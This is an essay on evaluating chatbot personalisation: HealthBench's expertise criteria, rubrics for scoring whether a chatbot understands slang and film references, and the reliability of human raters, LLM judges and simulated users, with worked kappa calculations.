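These models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current chatbots. The blind test is still worth copying. A team can ask its chatbot to explain the same thing to a beginner and an expert, shuffle the replies, and have people guess who each reply was for. If people can't tell, the chatbot isn't adapting to the user's knowledge, regardless of its average score.

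In that test, the chatbot is told who the reader is, but in ordinary use it has to work this out. Palta and colleagues estimated that in 57.4% of cases, the replies in the Copilot conversations assumed more knowledge than the user had shown, and in 4.2% they assumed less.

### HealthBench: yes/no criteria for doctors and patients

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests chatbots on 5,000 health conversations with lay people and professionals. It uses yes/no criteria instead of a five-point scale. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares HealthBench with a similar Chinese test, 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria, and half its conversations have 11 or more.

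Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) explain in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* that each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A language model decides which criteria the reply meets, adds up their points and divides the total by the positive points available. A total below zero counts as zero.

Suppose a nurse asks about a drug for a child. A physician might give 6 points for stating the dose per kilogram and 4 for mentioning what to monitor, and take away 3 for explaining what a milligram is. A reply that does all three gets (6 + 4 − 3)/10, or 0.7.

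Each conversation belongs to one of seven themes. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, describes one of them, "expertise-tailored communication", as matching complexity and terminology to a clinician or a lay person. Another, response depth, covers how much detail the user needs. Physicians write the criteria for a particular conversation, so they can decide what this user needs before anyone scores a reply, whereas with a general 1-to-5 rubric each rater has to decide.

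*MedPsy* (2026), which presents two small medical models, gives results by theme. The table shows percentages for the larger model and three other small open models. The Hard set contains 1,000 especially difficult conversations.

| Model | Expertise-tailored communication, all conversations | Expertise-tailored communication, Hard set | Communication quality, Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedPsy-4B | 79.3 | 55.3 | 71.3 |
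| MedGemma-27B | 73.0 | 44.7 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 71.0 | 45.0 | 74.6 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 62.7 | 31.7 | 71.7 |

These scores depend on the grader. *MedPsy* also graded overall performance with two other language models, and both gave lower scores than the one used for this table. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 46% on the Hard set, ahead of its successors GPT-5.1 (40%) and GPT-5.2 (42%), but those figures came from a different evaluation and combine all themes.

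The expertise theme score seems to depend mostly on things other than tailoring. The four models are almost 24 points apart on that theme, but within about three points of one another on communication (the last column), which covers whether a reply is clear and suitably technical. They also differ widely on completeness, from 29.6% for MedGemma-1.5-4B to 64.1% for MedPsy-4B, so a model can apparently lose most of its marks on the expertise theme by leaving things out. The comparison is rough, because the communication and completeness figures cover all seven themes.

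*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) evaluated the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. On 737 questions from the expertise theme, the summaries earned an average of 39.3% of the available points. But the study counted only the criteria for accuracy and completeness, so a summary could have earned full marks even if it was written for the wrong reader.

Yes/no criteria don't guarantee agreement either. Five LLM judges showed only modest agreement in *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026), and in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), physicians disagreed on whether a reply met a criterion in 22.5% of cases. The physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or lacked context, 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain, and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Raters may therefore agree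 more if they know the user's background, though these differences in uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

A team can combine the two methods by writing a few yes/no criteria for each test message and keeping the 1-to-5 score for the overall fit. For the ferritin question, a criterion for the patient might be that the reply explains what ferritin is, and one for the student might be that it doesn't spend a paragraph doing so. The team should report scores for the two groups separately. *ClinConsensus* labels 1,496 of its cases as professional and 1,004 as lay, which makes this easy.

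## Scoring the recognition of slang and media references

When a user quotes a film or uses slang, the rater must often judge what the chatbot knows from a sentence or two. Suppose a user writes, "hosting my in-laws again sunday. last year was the red wedding lol. any tips?" The Red Wedding is a scene in *Game of Thrones* in which the hosts of a wedding feast massacre their guests. The user means that last year's dinner went horribly wrong, probably because people quarrelled.

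### Four steps to a suitable reply

A chatbot has to recognize that the phrase is a reference, identify its source, work out what the user means by it here, and respond in a way that suits the user. Each reply below fails at a different step.

| Step | Reply that fails | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | How lovely to see them again after the wedding! Red flowers would be a nice reminder. | It takes the phrase literally |
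| Identifying the source | Ha, I hope Hugh Grant was on time for that one! Keep the menu simple. | It confuses the scene with *Four Weddings and a Funeral* |
| Grasping the meaning | A *Game of Thrones* party sounds fun! How about a Roman banquet this year? | It has the right series but thinks the dinner had a theme |
| Responding | Ha! Did you bar the doors before or after the band started? | It gets the joke but gives no tips |

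Recording which step failed helps the developer because the first three replies point to gaps in what the chatbot knows or infers, and the fourth to a problem with its style.

Identifying the source matters least. Many people use "gaslighting" correctly without knowing that it comes from a 1938 play, and much slang has no identifiable source. A wrong source mainly helps explain why a chatbot got the meaning wrong. *CIBuzzBench* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier test of Chinese memes, CHIME, that has separate tasks for explaining a meme's meaning and identifying its origin.

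### The Dobby ladder

The reference understanding rubric by Rahman and colleagues has the rater answer two questions with one score. The first is "Did the assistant understand the reference I made?" and the second is whether the assistant uses the same kind of references. A 5 requires the reply to build on the reference and add similar ones. A 4 is for a reply that shows clear understanding of the reference but may not make full use of it.

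A reply that shows perfect understanding of a reference but makes none of its own therefore can't get a 5. This applies even to users who, according to their profiles, dislike references or don't need any in return, although such a reply would suit them best.

The five example replies are for the student who wrote, "God, give this Dobby a sock!" The Malfoys, mentioned in two of the replies, are the family that owns Dobby.

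| Score | Words | Gets the student's meaning? | Harry Potter material |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 76 | Yes | The sock, Malfoy and a parody of Dobby's way of speaking |
| 4 | 46 | Yes | The sock and the Malfoys |
| 3 | 42 | Yes | Dobby's wish to be free |
| 2 | 33 | Roughly | Dobby's name |
| 1 | 19 | No sign of it | None |

Four of the five replies get the meaning at least roughly right, so the scores above 1 depend mostly on how much Harry Potter material a reply contains. The replies also get longer at every level, as in the violet sky example.

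The rubric describes a 2 as "Misinterpreted or responded generically", but the example reply is only generic. A chatbot that misread the joke and concluded that the student had cold feet would get the same 2 as one that recognized the joke but replied generically.

The student's message is also a weak test of comprehension, because the student begins by complaining about having to learn philosophy. A chatbot that did not recognize the Dobby reference could reply, "Sounds like you want to get out of that class," and seem to have understood it. The Red Wedding message is a better test because only the reference indicates that the dinner went badly.

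Average scores on this criterion ranged from 3.09 for Qwen3 to 3.95 for GPT-5, but they don't show whether the chatbots missed references or understood them without joking back. The result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggests that joking back mattered. The model averaged 3.18 as a chatbot, even though it also wrote the session agendas and played the users, so it presumably knew most of the references it planted. Ignorance of the references therefore probably explains little of its low score. Rahman and colleagues report that it sometimes broke character, which may explain part of it.

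Their human check may also have favoured joking back, since they praised the higher-scoring models partly for using references often.

### Separate scores for comprehension and use

Separate scores for comprehension and use would be clearer. The first would measure how well the reply shows that the chatbot understood the user's reference, and the second how well the chatbot's own references suit the user.

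The comprehension examples below are openings for a reply to the Red Wedding message. Each opening is followed by the same advice: "Keep the meal short and cook something you know well."

| Comprehension score | What the reply shows | Example opening |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The user's point, with no mistake about the source | Sounds like last year got ugly. |
| 4 | The user's point, with a mistake about the source | Sounds like last year got as ugly as that feast in *The Lord of the Rings*. |
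| 3 | That the phrase is a reference, but nothing about the user's point | Ha, another *Game of Thrones* fan. |
| 2 | That the phrase is a reference, with the wrong point | Ha, a *Game of Thrones* party sounds fun. |
| 1 | A literal reading | Congratulations on last year's wedding. |

The opening that scores 5 makes no reference. If a reply contains only the advice, the rater should write "no evidence" instead of a score. Under the *LikeBench* rubric, that reply would score 1 for missing or ignoring the reference.

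The score for use depends on what the user likes. The rater adds P for too playful or Q for too quiet.

| Use score | User who dislikes references | User who enjoys trading them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | No references | A new reference that fits the user's |
| 4 | Repeats the user's own reference (P) | Repeats the user's own reference (Q) |
| 3 | One new reference (P) | No references (Q) |
| 2 | Two new references (P) | A reference in every sentence (P) |
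| 1 | Three or more new references (P) | References instead of an answer (P) |

The Q scores stop at 3 because leaving out a joke rarely does much harm. If the rater doesn't know what the user likes, a reply with no references and a reply with one fitting reference should both get a 5, since a user who makes a joke may not want one back.

On these scales, the best Dobby reply scores 5 for comprehension with any user. For use, it scores 5 if the user enjoys trading references but 2 P if the user dislikes them, because it adds both Malfoy and the parody.

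Research on slang also supports separating the two scores. *Far Out* (2026) tested language models on Australian and Indian English slang. Average accuracy was at most 0.13 when the models had to supply a suitable slang term themselves, but reached 0.8 when they could choose from a list. Choosing is easier partly because a guess may be right, and because a model that supplies its own term may pick a reasonable one that the test doesn't accept. Even so, a chatbot that never uses a slang term may well recognise it.

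The opposite problem is using an expression without understanding it. Wang and colleagues asked six models whether Chinese internet expressions were insulting. With English prompts, the models averaged 57 out of 100 on the harmful expressions. This measure combines how many insults a model caught with how often its warnings were right. A chatbot that repeated an insult to sound friendly could score well for use, and the mistake would show up only in its comprehension score.

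### Why raters disagree about references

A rater who has never seen *Game of Thrones* might approve of the congratulations on last year's wedding. An LLM judge can recognize more films than any person, but it also has gaps, especially in recent slang and in languages other than English.

For *CIBuzzBench*, Wang and colleagues collected 3,001 Chinese internet expressions and asked the models to explain each one in English. People and an LLM scored the explanations from 0 to 5. In a second task, the models chose the best English equivalent from four options. The table gives the results with English prompts. The last column is roughly the percentage of correct choices.

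| Model | Explanation, human score | Explanation, LLM judge's score | Choosing an equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.10 | 4.12 | 88.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 3.50 | 3.94 | 82.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.23 | 3.69 | 87.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.11 | 3.57 | 79.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.09 | 3.49 | 79.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.02 | 2.98 | 82.3 |

The judge scored five of the six models higher than people did, although people scored only 200 explanations per model and the judge scored all of them. Expressions from films, television, games or celebrities were especially hard to match with an equivalent. When models chose wrongly, they mostly picked either a literal translation or an expression with a similar purpose but a different meaning. The first error resembles missing a reference, and the second resembles misunderstanding it.

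New words are even harder. *KoNeoBench* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,785 words that entered Korean between 2020 and 2024. Average scores were about 30 to 50 out of 100 on most tasks, including defining a word and identifying the words it came from. Most of the models came out after most of the words, so the models' release dates can't fully explain the low scores. Lee and colleagues suggest that the words may also be too rare. They took the words from newspapers and left out expressions that only one group uses, so a group's private slang could be even harder for a judge.

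The meaning of slang also varies between groups. "What's the tea?" is a request for gossip in queer slang, but in northern England it can mean "What's for dinner?" In *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (2026), models wrote definitions of queer slang and did worst on terms shared with other communities, such as speakers of African American English. They did better when the prompt said a term was queer slang than when it gave only the term. An example of the term in use also helped, particularly with slang terms. The scores measured similarity to a reference definition, so a correct definition in different words could lose marks. Still, the results suggest that a judge should know who is speaking and see the whole message.

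Slang also changes meaning over time. "Netflix and chill" began as a plain description of a quiet evening, but by 2015 it was a well-known euphemism for sex. A rater who applied the later meaning to a conversation from 2010 would mark down a sensible reply.

References are hardest to score when the chatbot doesn't respond to them. If a user jokes about the Red Wedding while asking for dinner advice and the chatbot gives only the advice, it may not know the scene, or it may have understood the joke and chosen not to mention it. To check, a team can copy the conversation and ask the chatbot in the copy, "What did the user mean by 'the red wedding'?" Raters can then score the answer for comprehension. They should report that score separately, because asking the question reveals that the phrase needs interpreting.

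Rahman and colleagues tested memory in a similar way. After the last session, each chatbot listed what it remembered about the user, and the simulated user checked every fact. Qwen3 recalled 43 correct facts per profile with 93% accuracy, and DeepSeek R1 recalled 17 with 86% accuracy, but DeepSeek's overall likability score was 28% higher. A chatbot may likewise recognize a reference without using it well.

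### Writing an answer key

A team can avoid much of this disagreement by giving raters an answer key for each message and having them read it before the reply. The key for the Red Wedding message might look like this.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Phrase | "the red wedding" |
| Source | A massacre of wedding guests in *Game of Thrones* |
| Meaning here | Last year's dinner went horribly wrong, probably because of a quarrel |
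| Date and group | Widely known among viewers since the 2013 television episode; the user wrote the message in 2026 |
| Signs of understanding | Sympathy about a bad evening, or advice on keeping the peace |
| Signs of misunderstanding | Congratulations, or ideas for decorations |
| Other acceptable readings | The food was a disaster |

As with NA, whoever wrote the message is the best judge, so they should write the key. The sample agenda in *LikeBench* has no field for what the Dobby line means, but adding one would take only a sentence. For recorded messages, the best substitute is someone from the user's age group and community.

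Lee and colleagues' word list is a good model for the source and date entries. Each word has a definition, an example of its use, the year of the survey that recorded it and, for blends and abbreviations, the words it came from. *Hokangseu*, for example, means a short break at a hotel close to home and combines "hotel" with *vacance* ("holiday"). Dictionary specialists reviewed the entries, and the team checked when each word first appeared in an archive of about 130 news outlets.

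Wang and colleagues tied each expression to a single documented meaning. GPT-5.5 drafted the English explanations and the multiple-choice options, graduate students checked them, and a group of seven confirmed the result. GPT-5.5 was also tested, so it might have had an advantage, but Gemini 3.1 Pro beat it on both tasks in the table. Other people who tried a sample of the multiple-choice questions chose the intended answer 95.3% of the time.

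A team can check its own key the same way, by showing the message to people from the user's group and asking what it means. If many of them give a meaning that isn't in the key, the team should add it. If the key listed only one meaning, raters would agree with each other, but they might all mark down a reasonable interpretation.

An LLM judge should receive only the glossary entry for the term it is scoring. In *From Utterances to Networks* (2026), a study of slang on Reddit, a model receives a comment, one slang term and the definition from that forum's glossary, then decides whether the comment uses the term in that sense. In another version of the task, the model receives the whole glossary and has to find the slang itself. The researchers had to delete reported terms that weren't in the comment.

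### Two ways of using a reference answer

In late 2026, two research teams gave LLM judges a reference answer to grade against. Both teams were scoring knowledge of social norms, such as whether to bring a gift when visiting, so their results are only indirect evidence about slang and film quotes.

*Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (Liang, Orel and colleagues, 2026) covers the 22 countries of the Arab League. GPT-4o scored the cultural appropriateness of each chatbot reply from 1 to 5, given the country, the question and a reference answer. The country matters because norms differ. In the paper's data, a visitor to Libya should avoid alcohol altogether, while most restaurants in Lebanon accept it.

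The judge's prompt defines a 5 as full alignment with the reference answer, but the version for human raters defines it as full alignment with "the cultural context". If a reply correctly describes a custom that the reference omits, a human rater could therefore give it a 5 while the judge gives it a lower score.

To check the judge, Liang and colleagues had native speakers from five countries score a sample of 100. For cultural fit, the rank correlation between their scores and the judge's was 0.71 in English and 0.67 in Arabic. In both languages this was lower than for general quality or for fluency and grammar, so cultural fit was the hardest of the three to judge, even with a reference answer. The judge's scores were consistent over three rounds, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.95, but this doesn't rule out the same mistakes being repeated in each round.

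The project also shows why people who know the culture should check a key. A language model drafted descriptions of preferred and discouraged behaviour from travel advice and other sources. For the English test set, local reviewers kept all 329 examples for Egypt but only 32 of 144 for Somalia.

In *NORMCRAFT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a system in which one model states the relevant norms and another uses them to write a reply. In one test, the judge, GPT-5.6-Luna, scored the stated norms from 0 to 4 by comparing them with a description of the culture. Zhang and colleagues told it not to use its "own cultural memory" to approve claims that the description didn't support. Liang and colleagues' prompt has no such rule, so their judge could score answers using what it had learned in training as well as the reference answer.

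The rubric takes marks off for additions that the description doesn't support, even if they are true, although Zhang and colleagues warn the judge that the description isn't a complete list of true facts. They also let the judge mark a description as not applicable if it has nothing to do with the question. The judge never used this option for the 1,885 descriptions in the three sets of results they checked, probably because the team had already removed irrelevant ones.

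Zhang and colleagues compared the judge with human scorers on a different test, using a different prompt that didn't include the rule about memory. Two people scored 200 replies to 50 scenarios, noting whether each reply mentioned the reference norm and which of its claims matched that norm. The kappa between them was 0.68 for the first task and 0.73 for the second, and their agreement with the judge was about the same. These are good results for a judge with a reference answer, but they don't show whether the rule helps.

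When the judge scored 483 replies a second time, it gave the same yes/no answer on whether a reply mentioned the norm in 93.2% of cases, but exactly the same share of matching claims in only about 60%. A share is harder to reproduce exactly than a yes/no answer, and it also depends on how the judge divides a reply into claims. For a reference, asking whether the reply shows the meaning in the key is therefore safer than asking what proportion of the reply does.

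A rule against judges relying on memory makes sense when they score comprehension, because the key gives the user's meaning. If a reply suggests another plausible meaning, the judge can flag it for the person who wrote the key. The rule would not work for scoring the chatbot's own use of references, because no key can list every joke a chatbot might make. To check the joke about Malfoy in the Dobby reply, the judge has to know who owned Dobby or look it up.

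## Choosing raters and measuring their agreement

The user, another person, an LLM judge and a simulated user can all score the same reply, and they may disagree just because they have different information. Suppose someone writes, "explain compound interest pls, keep it short", and the chatbot answers in three relaxed sentences. The user knows whether they understood the answer and liked its tone. Another person has to guess, and an LLM judge's scores are also guesses unless its prompt describes the user. A simulated user's profile may cover both points, but the simulated user never actually needed to learn about compound interest.

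| Rater | What they have to go on | Where they tend to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Their own wishes and knowledge | Their expectations of the chatbot affect the score |
| Another person | Whatever the team shows them | They misread what the user wants, or miss a reference |
| LLM judge | Whatever the team puts in the prompt | It gives generous scores, many ties, and different scores on different runs |
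| Simulated user | A written profile and an agenda | It drifts out of character, and may favour replies like its own |

### Users and other people

Users have the best evidence of what they wanted, but their ratings also reflect what they expected. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each use one of six GPT and Claude models for three tasks, including writing to an employer and inventing funny acronyms. Before starting, a third of the participants read an accurate page about their model, a third read a page that described a stronger model, and a third read one that described a weaker model.

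Before the tasks, people who had read about a stronger model rated theirs 5.46 out of 7 for intelligence, compared with 4.79 among people who had read about a weaker one. Using the models narrowed this gap but didn't close it. What people had read didn't affect the quality of their finished work, which depended on the model they actually used. Their ratings rose or fell according to whether the model met their expectations and how confident they felt working with it. The quality of their work didn't predict how their ratings changed.

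In the acronym task, expecting a strong model also led people to send more, shorter messages, so describing a chatbot favorably may change the writing style it has to match.

These were general impressions without anchors, and the effect on a formality score may be smaller. The team can still guard against it easily by hiding the model's name and not telling users which version is new.

Someone other than the user can score replies to many users by the same standard. Selecting and training raters helps, and *MENLO*'s trained native speakers agreed closely on localised tone. But if an outside rater and the user disagree, the rubric may be fine, and the rater may be unable to tell from the conversation what the user wanted. A team should therefore measure agreement among raters who have seen the same material, and separately compare their scores with users' scores.

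### LLM judges

Telling judges exactly what the user wants leaves them much less room to disagree about it. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests chatbots on questions whose best answers depend on a preference somewhere in a long conversation history. The judge's prompt includes the question, the reply and a statement of the preference, such as preferring traditional inns to modern hotels, so the judge doesn't have to find it in the history. Under the 1-to-5 rubric, a reply that suggests only modern hotels gets a 1, and one that suggests both kinds gets a 3.

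A model used as a judge may score the same reply differently each time. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had twelve models score replies to 5,000 prompts ten times each, with some randomness in the models' output. The most consistent models gave a reply their most common score in 70% to 80% of runs, and others in only 40% to 50%. Newer models can vary too. When Han and Kim ran judges three times on the same news summaries, GPT-6 Luna's scores differed between two runs 24.6% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5's only 2.2%. They had turned off the randomness for Haiku, which makes scores more repeatable but not more accurate.

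The scores that Girrbach and colleagues collected were also high. On a ten-point scale, some models' ratings averaged between 7 and 8 even for the worse of two replies to a prompt, and many pairs tied. The table shows results for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The "better" reply is the one GPT-4 preferred.

| Scale | Better reply scored higher | Tie | Worse reply scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
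| 1 to 5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| 1 to 10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |

The longer scale had fewer ties but more mistakes. These judges were scoring overall quality, so a rubric for a single criterion might spread the scores out more.

Girrbach and colleagues tested a way to break ties without adding levels. Before a model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible number. If it gives 60% to a 4 and 40% to a 5, the weighted score is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.4. Another reply might get 4.1, although both would have received a plain 4. For most of the models tested, weighted scores identified the better reply at least as often as plain ten-point scores did. The method requires access to the probabilities, and it doesn't correct a model's tendency to score too high.

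Judges also differ in how strict they are. In *Beyond Recall*, Gulaya (2026) gave seven judges test answers that contained the correct text followed by padding, all of which should have earned a 5. Three Claude models averaged 5.00 on them, GPT-4o 3.35 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 1.20. The study had no human raters, but a team can run a similar check by mixing replies with known scores into the set a judge rates. The rice replies would work once sorters have confirmed their scores. If the judge gives a 5 to "Yes, that is acceptable", it isn't applying the rubric.

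### The simulated user in *LikeBench*

In *LikeBench*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the profiles, played the users and scored the replies. It didn't receive the earlier turns when scoring, so its scores can't account for whether the chatbot had already explained a term or made the same joke.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also one of the five chatbots tested. Rahman and colleagues saw no evidence that it favoured its own replies, since it ranked fourth. This is weak evidence, because it could have inflated its own scores and still ranked fourth. Claude Sonnet 4, from the same company, ranked second.

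The human check of five profiles included no agreement coefficient, so it can at best support the order of the chatbots. Those profiles contain 250 turns per chatbot. Two people could have scored a hundred of those turns without seeing Claude's scores, and the team could then have calculated a coefficient for each criterion.

Another useful check is to add judge models from other companies. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how replies change when a prompt assigns the chatbot a role, such as cardiologist. One Qwen model was the simulated user, the main judge and one of the chatbots, so they had Gemini, GPT and Claude models rescore 200 pairs of its replies. All four judges found that the role made replies more expert, but the gain ranged from 0.05 to 0.37 points. On factual correctness, two judges found a small gain and two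 a small loss, so relying on a single judge could have given the wrong direction.

### Two raters and ten replies

Suppose two people, A and B, score ten replies for formality.

| Reply | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Rater B | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

They give the same score to five replies, so exact agreement is 50%. On the other five they are one point apart.

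Kappa compares that 50% with what chance would produce. A and B each give a 5 to 20% of the replies. If they had handed out their scores at random, both would give a 5 to the same reply 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. The same calculation gives 9% for a 4, 9% for a 3, 2% for a 2 and nothing for a 1, which adds up to 24%. Kappa is the improvement on chance divided by the largest possible improvement:

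(0.50 − 0.24) / (1 − 0.24) = 0.34

Quadratic-weighted kappa also takes account of how far apart the raters are. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, use it as their main measure of whether a judge agrees with people. It squares each gap, so a one-point gap counts as 1, a two-point gap as 4 and a four-point gap as 16. Here the average squared gap is 0.5, because half the gaps are one point and the rest are zero. Pairing every score from A with every score from B gives the average squared gap expected by chance, which is 2.5. Weighted kappa is then:

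1 − 0.5 / 2.5 = 0.80

The two results are far apart because plain kappa treats every disagreement as total, while weighted kappa treats these as minor. A and B have similar opinions of each reply but often put it on different sides of a boundary. The 0.80 is encouraging if a developer only wants to know which chatbot is better, but the 0.34 is more relevant if a 4 has to match the rubric's description of a 4. Another common version of weighted kappa uses the size of the gap without squaring it and gives 0.60, so readers need to know which version a report used.

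Both numbers also depend on which replies the raters score. Without replies 7 and 10, the only ones either rater scored below 3, exact agreement is still 50%. But plain kappa falls to 0.24 and weighted kappa to 0.59, because chance agreement is higher when all the scores are close together. A team could therefore make its rubric look better by adding very bad replies. The sample should contain the same mix of good and bad replies that the rubric will be used to score.

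Ten replies are also far too few. If B had given the first reply a 5, plain kappa would have been 0.48. A sample of about a hundred, with a margin of error for kappa, is more sensible. The team can estimate that margin by drawing many random samples from its rated replies, with repeats allowed, and recalculating kappa each time.

Kappa in its usual form covers only replies that both raters scored. If rater A marks 20 replies NA and rater B scores them all, the team should report that disagreement separately.

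### Expertise and register

Raters who agree well on one criterion may agree poorly on another. Ji and colleagues had three annotators check 100 pairs of replies, without telling them which replies came from prompts that assigned a role. The annotators and the judge answered the same yes/no questions about each reply, and those answers determined the reply's scores from 1 to 5. The table shows how well each annotator agreed with the judge.

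| Criterion | Kappa on the yes/no questions | Rho on the 1-to-5 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Expert depth | 0.76, 0.78, 0.76 | 0.89, 0.84, 0.84 |
| Perspective of the assigned role | 0.83, 0.77, 0.77 | 0.91, 0.88, 0.87 |
| Register | 0.36, 0.38, 0.54 | 0.37, 0.48, 0.40 |
| Style consistency across turns | 0.51, 0.06, 0.25 | 0.69, 0.36, 0.36 |

Expert depth includes weighing trade-offs and spotting unusual cases. Register covers whether the tone, genre and amount of terminology suit the task and audience. On style consistency, one annotator agreed with the judge barely more often than chance.

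The annotators also agreed poorly with one another on register and style consistency, so replacing the judge probably wouldn't solve the problem. But agreement on the role's perspective, which Ji and colleagues also class as style, was about as high as on expert depth. They suggest that the assigned role gave raters something definite to compare the reply with. A written target for register, such as "usually casual, dislikes emoji", might have the same effect.

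These results apply only loosely to an anchored rubric. Scores were based on yes-or-no questions, so a reply with no "yes" answers got a 1, one with three out of four got a 4, and one with all "yes" answers got a 5. Agreement could be better or worse when raters choose between five level descriptions instead. The questions also concerned the role, and a reply that sounds exactly like a cardiologist can still be too technical for the patient.

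### When judges agree with one another

Some teams use a panel of LLM judges and treat agreement among them as a sign that the scores are right. Han and Kim tested whether a clearer rubric would make the judges agree more with each other and with human raters. Five judges scored news summaries from SummEval, a dataset that includes expert ratings, on four criteria from 1 to 5. A language model first split each criterion into smaller parts. Han and Kim identified the parts on which the judges disagreed most and had the model rewrite them, without using any human scores.

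Krippendorff's alpha among the judges rose from 0.577 to 0.646. Rewriting the same number of other parts left alpha almost unchanged, so the gain depended on choosing parts the judges had disagreed about. But the judges' agreement with the experts did not improve, with Kendall's tau changing by −0.007, well within the margin of error. On two other collections, of health conversations and short dialogues, the rewriting had no clear effect on either kind of agreement.

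A likely reason is that a vague phrase has several reasonable meanings and a rewrite picks one. Suppose a rubric asks whether a reply "sounds natural" to a casual user, and a rewrite defines this as using contractions and slang. All five judges could then apply the definition consistently, even if the users only meant that a reply shouldn't read like a form letter. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find unclear wording, then deciding what it should mean from a small set of human scores or the original instructions.

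*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared agreement among LLM judges with agreement among people. Three people and five LLM judges scored 1,182 answers to questions about health, money and everyday life in eight Indian languages. The table gives the average correlation between two raters.

| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
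| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations (invented facts) | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

Linguistic acceptability is the closest of these criteria to tone. On it, two judges agreed as well as two people did, but a judge and a person agreed only 58% as well. The judges seem to share a view of good language that people don't. Averaging more judges didn't fix this, because the average moved towards the judges' shared view. On task quality, which depends on requirements a rater can verify, a judge and a person agreed 88% as well as two people did.

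The "geometry" comes from treating each rater's scores as an arrow. Two raters' arrows point the same way if their scores correlate perfectly and are at right angles if their scores are unrelated. In a related test on medical advice, Mukherjee and colleagues trained three models on human ratings. After training, the models used as much of the scale as people did, but the directions of their arrows hardly changed. A judge may therefore have a realistic spread of scores and still give high scores to the wrong replies.

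Teams can miss this problem if they compare a judge with the average of several people, which is easier to agree with because it has less random error than one person's scores. On task quality, the judges' correlation was 0.42 with individual people but 0.52 with the average of all three. Two people correlated at 0.47, so the second figure would make the judges seem better than people. A fair test compares both the judge and one person with the average of the other people.

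Most teams would do well to have at least three people similar to the intended users score about a hundred replies, then run this test for each criterion. The judge can then score the criteria on which it does about as well as the person set aside, and people should keep scoring the rest. The Ji and Mukherjee results suggest that the judge is more likely to reach that level on knowledge than on register.

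### Repairing a criterion

Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, advised relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80. The team may be able to repair a criterion that falls short, but the right repair depends on how the raters disagree. The team can investigate this by counting each pair of scores in a five-by-five grid and asking raters to note which words in the reply decided their score. The repairs below start with the one that changes the rubric least.

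| What the scores and notes show | Repair |
|---|---|
| One rater is consistently higher or lower than the others | Retrain that rater |
| Most disagreements are between the same two levels | Rewrite those levels |
| Raters base their scores on different features | Split the criterion into yes/no items |
| Raters still confuse two levels after a rewrite | Merge the levels |
| Agreement is still too low | Report the criterion descriptively |

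After each repair, the raters need to score new replies, because they may remember the old ones.

In **retraining**, the raters go through about ten disputed replies together and work out which words should have decided the score. This won't help A and B much, because their averages are close (3.5 and 3.4) and neither is consistently stricter. Retraining could also do harm if the raters come from different communities and disagree consistently. Speakers of two dialects may honestly differ about what sounds friendly, so the team should report their scores separately.

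If an LLM judge is consistently too strict or too lenient, the team can convert its scores. Hong and colleagues work out the conversion from 200 human-scored texts, in a system that also has the judge complete a fixed checklist and cite evidence. With GPT-4o scoring student essays, this system reached a weighted kappa of 0.71, compared with 0.44 when the model simply gave a score. For summaries, other methods did better with the Llama judges. Conversion also can't separate replies that people score 3, 4 and 5 if the judge gives them all a 5 for the same reasons.

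Raters A and B disagree twice between 3 and 4 and twice between 4 and 5, so the wording that separates those scores needs rewriting first. The best rewrite replaces an impression with something raters can see in the text. For example, "passable but a little off" could become "uses uncontracted forms such as 'it is' at least twice".

People should do the rewriting, or at least check it. In *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested changes to criteria for long research reports written by AI systems. They measured agreement between LLM judges and human experts with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and averages how accurately the judge uses each grade. Adding a few short examples to the criteria raised agreement by 0.01 to 0.04, but having a language model expand and rephrase the criteria lowered it by 0.15 to 0.22. Han and Kim saw no such drop when they told a model to rewrite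 a rubric without adding anything new, so the additions may have caused it.

Two raters can both follow the rubric and still give different scores if one focuses on slang and the other on sentence structure. Splitting the criterion into separate yes/no questions shows where they differ. For formality, the questions might include "Does the reply use a chatty word such as 'yep'?", "Does it use a formal word such as 'ensure'?" and "Does every sentence contain slang?" The last question detects replies that overuse slang. An LLM judge should answer each question in a separate call, because this greatly improved agreement on yes/no questions in experiments by Huynh and colleagues.

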